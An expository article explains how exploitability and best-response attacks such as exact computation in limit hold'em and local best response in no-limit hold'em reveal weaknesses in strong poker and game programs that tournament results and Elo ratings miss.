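# How targeted opponents exposed large weaknesses in strong game-playing programs

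## What a best response measures and match results do not

Programs that play chess, Go or poker usually earn their reputation in tournaments against other programs or in matches against professional players. Researchers can also judge a program by holding it fixed and looking for the opponent that wins the most from it, even if that opponent would do badly against anybody else. The two methods sometimes give very different results.

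The best three programs in the two-player no-limit hold'em event of the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition finished less than 24 mbb/g apart. The unit is thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) reports that a simple attacking program won more than 3,000 mbb/g from each of four entrants, two from this top three and two from earlier years. A player who folded every hand immediately would lose only 750 mbb/g. The two results do not conflict, because they measure different things, and game theory has terms for the difference.

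### Equilibrium, best response and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, whatever one player wins the other loses. In game theory, a strategy gives the probability of each legal action in every situation a player could face. A program that does not learn during play amounts to one fixed strategy, even if nobody has written it out in full.

The best response to a fixed strategy is the strategy that earns the most against it, though it may do poorly against others. It doesn't need to randomise, because a fixed opponent never adapts to it. In *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, Schmid (2021) makes this point for games without hidden information.

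A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game has a single value, *v*, such that one player can secure at least *v* on average against any opponent and the other can hold that player to *v*. An equilibrium strategy secures this amount, so someone who plays an equilibrium from both seats (White and Black, or small blind and big blind) cannot lose on average to anyone. Schmid cautions that an equilibrium strategy may fail to profit from an opponent's blunders, and that the guarantee disappears in games with three or more players.

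Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. Write *u*(σ, τ) for the average payoff to a player who uses strategy σ against τ, and *b*(σ) for the best response to σ. Then

exploitability of σ = *v* − *u*(σ, *b*(σ)),

the value of the game minus what σ earns against its worst opponent. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) gives the definition in this form. Seen from the attacker's side, it is how much more a best response earns than an equilibrium opponent could be sure of earning. It is zero for an equilibrium strategy and positive for everything else.

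Many games treat the two seats differently, so a program needs a strategy for each. NashConv is the sum of the two strategies' shortfalls. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) shows that the value of the game cancels out of this sum, because one seat's value is the negative of the other's. NashConv is then the best response's winnings from one seat plus its winnings from the other. It can therefore be calculated without finding the value of the game, which for a large game is about as hard as solving it.

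Definitions of exploitability differ by a factor of two, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) defines exploitability in a two-player game as half of NashConv, and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also averages over the two players, but *ApproxED* (2023) uses both terms for the same quantity. The halved version is natural for poker because players swap seats from hand to hand, so half of NashConv is the average amount a best response would win per hand over a long match.

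### Rock, paper, scissors

A win counts +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The value of the game is 0, and the equilibrium strategy is to play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. The table shows an attacker's average winnings per game against that strategy, against a player who always plays rock, and against one who plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each.

| Strategy under attack | Attacker plays rock | Attacker plays paper | Attacker plays scissors | Exploitability |
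|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40/30/30 | 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always rock | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 |

In the middle row, paper wins the 40% of games in which the opponent plays rock and loses the 30% in which the opponent plays scissors, for a gain of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per game. Rock wins 30% and loses 30%, while scissors wins 30% and loses 40%. Paper is therefore the best response. The mixed strategy earns −0.1 against paper, so the strategy's exploitability is 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1 per game.

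Suppose the three strategies in the left-hand column play each other in a tournament. The uniform player breaks even with everyone. The 40/30/30 player also breaks even with always-rock, because its paper wins exactly as often as its scissors loses. Every pairing therefore evens out over a long match, and the tournament ends in a three-way tie between a perfect player, a slightly flawed one and one that loses every game to paper. Playing more games would only confirm the tie more precisely.

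Timbers and colleagues found a milder version of this in Leduc poker, a toy game small enough to calculate a best response exactly. They trained an agent with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it lost 0.72 per game against a strategy from CFR+, an algorithm for approximating equilibria. The agent's NashConv was 4.78, so a best response would have won 2.39 per game on average, more than three times as much. A player choosing its actions at random has a NashConv of 4.74, so by this measure training had not made the agent any harder to exploit. The match result alone would not have shown this.

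### Why a successful attack proves more than a failed one

An attacker can show that a program is weak without computing the best response to it. No legal strategy can win more on average against the program than the best response does, so any attacker's average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. Lisý and Bowling rely on this when they report the winnings of an attacker they know is crude. They give confidence intervals because the cards are random and a match is finite, so the measured winnings carry statistical error.

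Under the rules, the attacker may know the victim's strategy but may not see the victim's cards. The strategy includes how often the victim would bet or fold with each possible hand, and the attacker may know it because a best response is by definition a response to a known strategy. Timbers and colleagues make their attacker search over the hands the victim could hold, weighted by probability, rather than the true deal, because an attacker that saw the deal could win more than any legitimate best response.

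An attacker can fail to find a weakness that exists. In the rock-paper-scissors table, an attacker who tries only rock and scissors misses the weakness of the 40/30/30 player. Lisý and Bowling give a more extreme example, a poker player who calls every bet regardless of the cards, in a game where both sides start each hand with 200 big blinds. The best response waits until all the cards are dealt, then bets everything if it is more likely than not to be ahead. It does so on half of the hands, winning three quarters of those bets and losing one quarter, for an average profit of about 50 big blinds a hand, or 50,000 mbb/g. An attacker that may only fold or call wins nothing from the same player.

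The same thing happened with a serious program, which distinguished every possible hand but had worked out its strategy for only a few bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling's attacker lost 536 mbb/g when it used the same few bet sizes, although a full best response limited to those bets would have won 90. When they let the attacker choose from 56 betting options, it won 2,403. The first experiment alone would have given a negative lower bound on a best response's winnings, which provides no information about the program.

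Exploitability is also a very blunt measure in chess and Go. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. They suggest also looking at how hard the attack was to find, for instance how much training it took. This difficulty is a large part of the evidence in board games. In poker, the amount won or lost varies, so the size of the loss is informative in itself.

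### Why the exact answer is usually out of reach

Computing a best response is simple in principle. For a game without hidden information, Schmid describes a procedure that makes one pass through the game tree (the diagram of all possible sequences of moves), working backward from the end. The value of each final position is its payoff. Where the attacker is to move, the value is that of the best continuation. Where the victim or chance moves, the value is the average over the continuations, weighted by their known probabilities. Hidden cards make the calculation harder because the attacker must act the same way in all situations it cannot tell apart, and the calculation still has to cover the whole game.

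A best response is hard to compute when the game tree is large. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted decision points, each of which groups all the situations that look the same to the player who has to act. Two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix every bet size, has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, which is manageable with effort. The no-limit game used in the annual competition lets a player bet almost any whole number of dollars up to a stack of 20,000, and it has about 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹. Merging card combinations that differ only in ways irrelevant to the play reduces this to 2.8 × 10¹⁶⁰, which is still unmanageable. Johanson's program took nearly two days to count the decision points, even with a shortcut that avoids visiting them one by one.

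The figure usually given for Go, about 10¹⁷⁰, is the number of legal positions on the standard 19 × 19 board. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) computed it exactly in *Combinatorics of Go*. The number of possible games is far larger. Under the rules in that paper, no move may recreate an earlier position, so which moves are legal depends on the game's history as well as the current position.

These game trees are too large to search in full, but researchers can look for a good attack instead of the best one. Fixing the victim's strategy makes this much easier, because the victim becomes part of the environment and the attacker faces an ordinary one-player learning problem, to which standard reinforcement-learning methods apply. The result is only a lower bound on how well a best response would do against the victim.

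### Self-play, populations and ratings

Many of the strongest game programs learn by self-play, which means playing against current or past copies of themselves. Developers often keep old versions, or train several agents side by side, and draw training opponents from the whole collection. Such a collection is called a population. DeepMind called the one it used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, the league.

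A program can keep beating its earlier selves without approaching perfect play. Schmid examines an idealised version of this process, in which each new strategy is an exact best response to the previous one. If the sequence settles, the result is a Nash equilibrium, since each side is then a best response to the other. But it may never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, the sequence cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Every version wins all its games against its predecessor, yet is as exploitable as a strategy can be. Hidden information is not the cause, because Schmid constructs a similar failure in a game without it.

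Measurement has a related problem. Once self-play has carried agents far past human level, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, observe, the only opponents left to evaluate them against are each other. The usual tool is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Each player has a number, and the formula gives the probability that A beats B as

1 / (1 + 10^((*r*_B − *r*_A)/400)),

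so that a lead of 400 points means about ten wins in eleven games. After each game a player's rating moves by the difference between the result and the prediction, multiplied by a constant, typically 16 or 32. Elo remains in wide use; *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) mentions the public Chatbot Arena ranking of language models.

The rating formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating does not change its predictions. A rating therefore doesn't show how far a player is from perfect play unless the pool includes a perfect player. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) used one for the game of Hex, a program called MoHex that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, and set its rating to zero. No perfect player is available for full-sized Go or no-limit hold'em.

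Balduzzi and colleagues also prove that ratings stop changing once each player's predicted total of wins across the pool matches its actual total. These totals do not show who beat whom. Rock, paper and scissors all receive the same rating, so the formula predicts an even contest between rock and paper. Results in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A are called non-transitive, and they occur among real programs. One version of DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second version beat the Go program Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to a pool of eight programs gave the wrong favourite in two of those three pairings.

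Even without a cycle, an agent's rating depends on who was in the pool. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. With ten copies of B in the pool, games against B far outnumber the rest, and the ratings predict that A will beat C only 63% of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues note that anyone can inflate an agent's rating by adding copies of an opponent it beats. Near-copies are normal in a self-play population, where many members are slightly different versions of one program. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on a program for Chinese chess, computes Elo ratings inside the training population and acknowledges that one player's improvement may mean little in a non-transitive game, since others can still beat it.

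Balduzzi and colleagues propose a better rating method called Nash averaging. It treats the table of results as a game and rates each agent by how it does against an equilibrium mixture of the pool, so adding copies of an agent doesn't change the ratings. But it still relies on games that have been played. If the pool holds only rock and scissors players, rock never loses, and no rating method can detect its weakness to paper until someone enters a paper player.

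## Limit hold'em, where exploitability can be computed exactly

Two-player limit Texas hold'em is the one large poker game in which researchers have computed the exact exploitability of serious programs. Each player holds two private cards, and five public cards appear in stages: three (the flop), then one, then one more. Players bet before the flop and after each stage. The game has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points and seemed too large for computing an exact best response until *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) introduced a faster method.

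The attacker needs the victim's complete strategy, which several competitors agreed to provide. The calculation covers every possible deal, so the attacker's winnings have no sampling error.

### From ten years to one day

The conventional method of computing exploitability visits every state of the game once. Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, counting both players' hidden cards, so a computer that examined three billion a second would need about ten years. Johanson and colleagues get the same answer with much less computation.

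The calculation goes through the public tree, which contains only the bets and the public cards. At each point it keeps a list giving, for every hand the victim could hold, the probability that the victim would have reached that point with that hand. The victim cannot see the attacker's cards, so the same list applies whatever the attacker holds. The conventional method looks these probabilities up again for each of the attacker's possible hands, of which there can be 1,326. The researchers estimate that sharing the list made the calculation about 110 times faster.

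The calculation works backward from the ends of the tree, carrying a second list with the value of the position for each hand the attacker could hold. It proceeds as it would in a game without hidden information, except that it picks the attacker's best action separately for each hand. At the start of the game, the list gives the best response's winnings.

If nobody folds, the players compare cards in a showdown. Each player then has 1,081 possible hands, and checking every pair would take more than a million comparisons. Johanson and colleagues instead sort the hands by strength. To value one of the attacker's hands, they need only the total probability of the victim's weaker hands and that of the stronger ones. These totals change only slightly from one hand to the next, so they can value every hand in a single pass up the sorted list. Two players can't hold the same card, so the calculation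 subtracts the victim's hands that contain either of the attacker's cards, then adds back the one hand that contains both, which it subtracted twice. This method made the evaluation 7.7 times faster.

Suits have no rank in poker, so many deals are equivalent, differing only in which suit is which. Evaluating one deal from each group of equivalent deals, and weighting it by the size of the group, makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. The result is exact only if the victim plays equivalent hands identically.

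The rest of the speedup comes from running the calculation in parallel. Seven betting sequences lead to the flop, and there are 1,755 different flops once equivalent ones are merged. For the two seats, that makes 24,570 separate calculations of about four and a half minutes each. Together they take 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72.

### The 2010 competition

Johanson and colleagues applied the method to programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. For scale, a player who always calls is exploitable for 1,163 mbb/g, and one who always raises for 3,698 mbb/g. Professionals' rule of thumb is that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb/g.

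The competition had two limit events. The run-off repeatedly eliminated the weakest program, and the bankroll event ranked programs by total winnings. The University of Alberta (2010), which entered the Hyperborean programs, published the top three in each. The table lists those placings with each program's exploitability and its result against Rockhopper, the run-off winner.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/g) | Top-three placing |
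|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (run-off version) | 135 | −3 ± 2 | 3rd, run-off |
| Hyperborean (bankroll version) | 141 | −1 ± 4 | 2nd, bankroll |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 ± 2 | 2nd, run-off |
| Rockhopper | 300 | – | 1st, run-off |
| GS6 | 318 | −37 ± 6 | none |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 ± 2 | 1st, bankroll |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 ± 5 | none |

Among the top three programs in the run-off, the more exploitable a program was, the higher it finished. PULPO, the bankroll winner, was nearly three times as exploitable as the second-placed Hyperborean program. Littlerock was the most exploitable program and also lost the most to Rockhopper, but four programs that lost no more than 9 mbb/g to Rockhopper ranged in exploitability from 135 to 399 mbb/g.

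PULPO's author was not trying to approximate an equilibrium, and accepted higher exploitability to win more from weak opponents. The bankroll event rewarded those larger winnings, which helps explain PULPO's result.

### Polaris

The University of Alberta also built Polaris, which played two matches against professionals. It played Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in 2007 and seven players from a poker coaching website in 2008, according to the University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine*. Both matches used duplicate deals, in which the computer and a human receive the same cards in separate games to reduce the effect of luck. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports that Polaris narrowly lost the first match and narrowly won the second.

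The 2007 version was exploitable for 276 mbb/g. The 2008 version had five component strategies, which Johanson and colleagues measured separately and found exploitable for 227 to 264 mbb/g. A best response to any of them would win about five times what a professional hopes to win, even though the program had just beaten professionals.

The professionals did not necessarily miss something obvious, because they had to infer the program's strategy from the hands they played. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent who did not know the complete strategy in advance would be unlikely to win even the 135 mbb/g available against the best 2010 program.

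The developers deliberately distorted four of the 2008 components. To make one of them more aggressive, for example, they trained it in a game that paid 7% extra for every win. Its exploitability was 227 mbb/g, slightly lower than the 235 mbb/g of the undistorted component trained on the same abstraction, even though the distortion should have moved it away from equilibrium and made it easier to exploit. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the distortion may have hidden some of the errors introduced by the abstraction.

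### When a better solution to the smaller game is a worse strategy

Most competitors used an abstraction, a smaller version of the game that treats all hands in a group as the same. They solved it, often with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). In CFR, two strategies play each other repeatedly, and at every decision each shifts toward the actions that would have earned more so far. Their averages over time approach an equilibrium of the game they train in.

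Johanson and colleagues found that training a program longer on an abstraction, a smaller version of the game, could make it easier to exploit in the full game. Exploitability in the abstract game kept falling, but in the full game it fell quickly and then rose slowly and steadily. *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) gives figures for two abstractions of about 57 million decision points each. With one, exploitability in the full game fell to 277 milli-big-blinds per game (mbb/g) and then rose to 305. With the other, it fell to 241 and then rose to 289. Both lows came within the first hour, so most of the training made the programs easier to exploit.

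The researchers call this overfitting, the term used when a statistical model fits its training data more and more closely while its predictions on new data get worse. The training opponent has the same blind spots as the program, so training doesn't correct mistakes that only a better-informed opponent could exploit.

*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) had already shown that a finer abstraction could produce a more exploitable strategy. It used Leduc hold'em, which has a six-card deck of two kings, two queens and two jacks. When neither player could tell a jack from a queen in the initial deal, the solution was exploitable for 272 thousandths of a small bet per hand. When both could tell all three ranks apart, the figure rose to 360. A game may have several equilibria, but even the least exploitable equilibrium of the finer game was exploitable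 for 358, so the increase cannot be explained by which one the solver found.

A small example from the same paper shows how this can happen. One player chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and the row player wins the number in that cell.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If the abstraction leaves the row player only B and the column player only c, the solution is B, which earns at least 5 in the full game whatever the column player does. If the abstraction is then refined to give the row player A as well, the solution changes to A, because A earns 8 against c and B earns only 5. But in the full game the column player can answer A with d, and the row player then earns nothing. The full game's equilibrium is to play B eight times in nine, which guarantees 5⅓ on average. Adding an option has therefore raised the solution's exploitability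 from ⅓ to 5⅓.

Waugh and colleagues proved that refining a player's abstraction cannot make its strategy more exploitable if the opponent's side of the game is left complete. The solution is then the strategy that does best against an unrestricted opponent, and having more strategies to choose from cannot make the best one worse. In Leduc, a player trained against an unrestricted opponent was exploitable for 219, even though it had no information about its private card until the public card appeared. Players with full information who trained against restricted opponents were exploitable for between 346 and 491.

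Exact calculations for limit hold'em did not support Waugh and colleagues' expectation that such reversals would be common in larger poker games too. Johanson and colleagues tried four methods of grouping hands in 2011, and with each method larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies. That result is not guaranteed, but in practice overfitting was the more serious problem.

### Training against a best response

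Ordinary CFR would have needed 140 terabytes of memory to leave the opponent's side of limit hold'em unabstracted. The 2012 paper introduced CFR-BR, an algorithm that avoids this. The learner stays inside its abstraction, but the training opponent plays the full game and responds as well as it can to the learner's current strategy. Computing a complete best response in every training iteration would take far too long, so each iteration samples some public cards and computes a best response only for the play that follows them. The opponent uses CFR to learn how to play the earlier part of the game.

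With CFR-BR, the two abstractions that had ended at 305 and 289 mbb/g produced strategies exploitable for 93 and 61. Both had always been able to represent much better strategies than the usual training found. With an abstraction so coarse that the strategy would fit on a floppy disk, CFR-BR reached 176, well below Rockhopper's 300. With the abstraction used by the 2011 Hyperborean program, it cut exploitability from 104 to 41. The researchers kept that run going after submitting the paper, and it eventually reached 37 (Johanson 2016, *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*).

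In direct matches, however, the new strategies lost to the ordinary CFR strategies from the same abstractions, by about 25 mbb/g in one case and 18 in the other. A developer who chose between them by playing matches would have kept the ordinary strategies, which were three to five times as exploitable. Davis (2015) describes extensive evidence that exploitability can be a poor predictor of one-on-one results against a variety of opponents.

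### Cepheus

Bowling and colleagues announced in January 2015 that their program Cepheus had essentially solved the game. Cepheus merges hands that differ only by a relabelling of suits and otherwise uses no abstraction, which leaves about 1.4 × 10¹³ decision points. The researchers trained it with CFR+, a variant of CFR that goes through the whole game in every iteration and returns to a neglected action as soon as it proves useful. Training took 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each.

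Cepheus is exploitable for 0.986 mbb/g. Bowling and colleagues had set a threshold of 1 mbb/g by imagining an opponent who plays a perfect best response for 70 years, 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour. That comes to about 61 million hands. The standard deviation of a single hand is about 5,000 mbb, so the average result over such a lifetime would fall short of its expected value by at least

1.64 × 5,000 / √61,320,000 ≈ 1.05 mbb/g

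about one time in twenty. Even after a lifetime of perfect play, the opponent would have a one-in-twenty chance of being behind.

Cepheus also gave the researchers a nearly perfect opponent for the older Alberta programs. They played a million pairs of duplicate hands with each.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
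| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Every Hyperborean and Polaris program would lose at least ten times as much to a best response as it lost to Cepheus, which plays safely and does not adapt to exploit an opponent's mistakes. Results against Cepheus can therefore be a misleading guide to exploitability. The 2009 program did slightly better against Cepheus than its predecessor did, by about the margin of error, but its exploitability was 174 mbb/g higher. Its developers had solved the game in separate fragments, which allowed a much finer abstraction but gave no guarantee about exploitability.

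Exploitability fell by more than half between 2007 and 2010, before anyone could measure it, as developers solved larger abstractions. The exact calculation then revealed the overfitting that CFR-BR was designed to avoid, and it also affected the final version of Cepheus. CFR normally requires the average of all the strategies produced during training, so the researchers used part of their computing time to calculate one. They discarded it after finding that it was more exploitable than the latest strategy. Ordinary matches would have been little help with such choices because the margin of error over 100,000 hands without duplicate deals is 31 mbb/g, which is more than any program in the table lost to Cepheus.

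## Local best response against the best no-limit poker bots of 2016

No-limit hold'em is far too large for the exact best-response calculation that worked for limit hold'em. In 2013 Johanson wrote that research on no-limit programs needed an equivalent, and suggested finding or inventing a smaller no-limit game in which researchers could compute a true best response.

Lisý and Bowling tested programs in the full game but found only a lower bound on their exploitability. Their attacker, local best response (LBR), tracks the opponent's possible cards exactly but looks only one action ahead. They ran it against two of the top three programs from the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition and two older entries from the University of Alberta. Until then, researchers had judged no-limit programs by playing them against each other.

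### How the bots were built

All these bots, like most of the limit programs, played a strategy computed by solving an abstraction, a simplified version of the game. No-limit hold'em requires simplifying the bets as well as the cards, whereas limit hold'em requires simplifying only the cards. A no-limit bot therefore needs a way to respond when an opponent bets an amount that the abstraction leaves out.

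Card abstraction groups private cards that have similar strength and chances of improving as more public cards appear. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes how Ganzfried and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University did this for the program Claudico. They first grouped similar flops, then grouped the players' private cards separately for each group of flops and each later betting round. They did not group cards before the flop.

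Bet abstraction limits the players to a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot (the chips bet so far in the hand). Johanson points out that a player with $20,000 gains little from treating a $99 bet differently from a $101 bet, but the competition bots had to leave much wider gaps between bet sizes.

Baby Tartanian8, another Carnegie Mellon program, won the 2016 competition. In *Baby Tartanian8*, Brown and Sandholm (2016) explain that they gave the opponent more bet sizes than they gave their own program, so that the program would have a prepared answer to bets it would never make itself. They chose the sizes by looking at which actions smaller versions of the program used most. Because the two players had different bet sizes in this abstraction, they had to solve it twice, once for each seat. Each version's game tree had 1.6 × 10¹⁴ nodes, compared with about 10¹⁶⁵ in the full game.

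They solved both with a form of CFR, the self-play method behind many of the limit programs. Their version sampled part of the game in each iteration. It also skipped actions that had done badly so far, though nobody had proved that this shortcut would lead to an equilibrium. They turned the shortcut off for the last five days because it seemed to hurt the strategy as it neared convergence. The whole computation took about 2 million core hours on a supercomputer.

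### When an opponent makes an unfamiliar bet

A bot that has prepared for bets of half the pot and the whole pot still has to respond if someone bets 70% of the pot. Such bots use translation, which means they treat the real bet as one of the nearby sizes in the abstraction and look up the reply to that size. Hard translation always picks the size it counts as closest. Soft translation picks randomly between the neighbouring sizes, with probabilities that depend on how close each one is.

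Claudico used a soft method, the pseudo-harmonic mapping. Let *x* be the opponent's bet as a fraction of the pot, *A* the nearest smaller size in the abstraction and *B* the nearest larger one. The program treats the bet as *A* with probability

*f*(*x*) = (*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / ((*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*))

and otherwise as *B*. Ganzfried's example is a bet of 100 chips into a pot of 500, so *x* is 0.2. If the neighbouring options are a check (declining to bet, so *A* = 0) and a quarter of the pot (*B* = 0.25), then *f*(*x*) = 0.05 / (0.25 × 1.2) = 1/6. One time in six, Claudico would respond as if its opponent had not bet at all.

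Translation also gives the bot the wrong pot size for the rest of the hand. Suppose the abstraction has nothing between a bet of one pot and a bet of ten pots, and the opponent bets two. The formula maps this to a one-pot bet about 59% of the time. If the bot then calls (matches the bet), the real pot is five times its original size, but the bot continues with a strategy for a pot that has tripled. The other 41% of the time, it uses a strategy for a pot 21 times the original size.

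Claudico played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals in 2015, and Ganzfried blames translation for two of its worst folds. In one hand, it held an ace and a four of the same suit and had put in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips before the flop. Calling would have been profitable if it won about a quarter of the time, and it would have won about a third of the time against the opponent's pair of nines. It folded because it had translated the opponent's raise to a smaller one, and was following a strategy for having put in only about 7,000.

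In the other hand, the professional raised on the flop by slightly less than the smallest raise in Claudico's abstraction. The formula gave a 3% chance of treating this raise as a call, and Claudico did treat it as one. It later folded a strong hand after putting in about three quarters of its chips. Doug Polk, one of the professionals, later went through the logs with the developers and agreed that both folds were reasonable for the pot sizes Claudico had been using. Ganzfried had the impression that Polk considered this Claudico's biggest weakness.

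Ganzfried calls this the off-tree problem, and he doesn't think a better formula would solve it. Adding bet sizes narrows the gaps, but some will remain because the abstraction has to stay small enough to solve. Some of the Alberta programs tried to bring the real pot back into line with the abstract one by making an odd-sized bet, but this meant making a bet they would not otherwise have made.

### The 2016 results and the missing winner

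Like the limit events of 2010, the no-limit event ranked programs by total winnings and by a run-off. Baby Tartanian8 won on total winnings but at first placed third in the run-off. Six months later the organisers corrected the run-off because the extra matches meant to separate the top four programs had all used the same sequence of cards (Waugh, 2016, *ACPC 2016*). New matches put Baby Tartanian8 first, Slumbot (by Eric Jackson) second and Act1 (by Tim Reiff) third, and the differences were statistically significant.

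The bots' losses to one another were small. Slumbot lost 12 ± 10 mbb/g to Baby Tartanian8, and Act1 lost an average of 17 ± 14 mbb/g against the other two.

Lisý and Bowling asked the developers of all three programs to take part, but only Jackson and Reiff could support the tests before the paper's deadline, so the results don't include Baby Tartanian8. Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable because of how its developers had made it fit the competition's disk limit.

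The full strategy took up 16 terabytes, but the limit was 200 gigabytes. Brown and Sandholm saved space by "purifying" the strategy, which means storing a single action for each situation instead of a set of probabilities. They did not purify play before the flop, because that part needed only 170 kilobytes and they wanted to make the program harder to exploit. A purified bot reveals more about its cards, because each bet rules out all the cards with which it never bets in that situation.

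Nobody has confirmed this expectation for Baby Tartanian8. Ganzfried mentions a limit hold'em program that became less exploitable when its developers applied a milder form of the same treatment, rounding its small probabilities down to zero.

The two older bots were the 2013 and 2014 versions of Alberta's Hyperborean. The 2014 version was also a strong competitor. The Annual Computer Poker Competition lists no statistically significant margin among Hyperborean, Slumbot and Prelude in that year's no-limit run-off.

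### How LBR chooses an action

LBR plays ordinary hands of poker against the bot and does its calculations as it goes. Its most important tool is the opponent's range, a list of the probabilities that the opponent holds each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. At the start of a hand, LBR rules out the pairs that include one of its own cards and gives the rest equal probability.

It updates the range every time the opponent acts. Write π(*h*) for the probability that the opponent holds the pair *h*, and σ(*s*, *h*, *a*) for the probability that the bot would take action *a* with that pair, given the public cards and the betting so far (*s*). After seeing the opponent take action *a*, LBR sets

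π(*h*) ← π(*h*) · σ(*s*, *h*, *a*)

for every pair and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule. It gives the exact range because LBR knows the bot's strategy and doesn't group any cards.

Suppose all five public cards are out and the bot acts first in the last betting round. Of the bot's possible hands, 20% are worse than LBR's, 40% are slightly better and 40% are strong. The bot checks with 80% of the worse hands (it bluffs with the rest), all of the slightly better ones and 60% of the strong ones. After the bot checks, LBR multiplies each group's share by how often the bot checks with it, which gives 0.16, 0.40 and 0.24. It then divides each by their total, 0.80, so the new range is 20% worse hands, 50% slightly better and 30% strong.

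LBR then compares its options, counting a fold as worth zero. It assumes that the opponent may fold immediately after LBR's action, but that otherwise both players will check or call until the end of the hand. Under that assumption, it only needs to know how often it would win a showdown. It finds this probability, *wp*, by going through every way the remaining public cards could fall. The value of calling is

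U(call) = *wp* · pot − (1 − *wp*) · asked,

where "asked" is the number of chips LBR must add to match the opponent. When there is nothing to match, the same formula gives the value of a check. If the opponent has bet 4 blinds into a pot of 4, the pot is now 8 and LBR is asked for 4, so calling is profitable if LBR wins more than a third of the time.

To value a bet, LBR first adds up the probability, *fp*, that the opponent would fold to it. It then removes the folding hands from the range and recalculates its chance of winning against the hands that are left, *wp*′. The value of betting *a* chips is

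U(bet *a*) = *fp* · pot + (1 − *fp*) · [*wp*′ · (pot + *a*) − (1 − *wp*′) · (asked + *a*)].

LBR does this for every bet size it may use and takes the action with the highest value. If no action is worth more than zero, it folds.

In the example, let the pot be 4 big blinds, and suppose the bot would fold everything except its strong hands to a pot-sized bet. If LBR checks, it wins the showdown 20% of the time, so

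U(check) = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

If it bets 4 blinds, the opponent folds 70% of the time. The remaining hands all beat LBR's, so *wp*′ is zero and

U(bet) = 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (0 × 8 − 1 × 4) = 2.8 − 1.2 = 1.6.

LBR bets, although it loses on average when the bot calls. It profits because the bot folds slightly better hands that would have won a showdown. Betting would be worth more than checking whenever the bot folds more than 60% of the time.

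Looking one action ahead works well here because the hand is nearly over. Earlier in a hand, more rounds of betting remain, and LBR's calculation leaves them all out, including LBR's own later bets.

### Access and computing

LBR requires access to the bot's strategy for every pair of cards the bot might hold. Jackson and Reiff provided their bots and wrote the software that gave LBR this access. Opponents in the competition did not have it, so LBR's winnings do not estimate what a rival program could have won there.

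Soft translation makes the bot's exact probabilities hard to obtain, because the bot may interpret the same bet differently each time. Lisý and Bowling query the bot several times and average the results. They then draw a new sample to determine the bot's action, so the earlier queries don't reveal that particular action to LBR. LBR's average winnings therefore remain a lower bound on the bot's exploitability.

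With *n* bet sizes to consider, the queries also make a hand take up to 1,326*n* + 1 times as long as a normal one, or about 74,000 times as long for 56 sizes. A hand takes only about *n* + 1 times as long if the bot spends most of its time solving the end of each hand as it plays, because one such calculation covers all the bot's possible cards.

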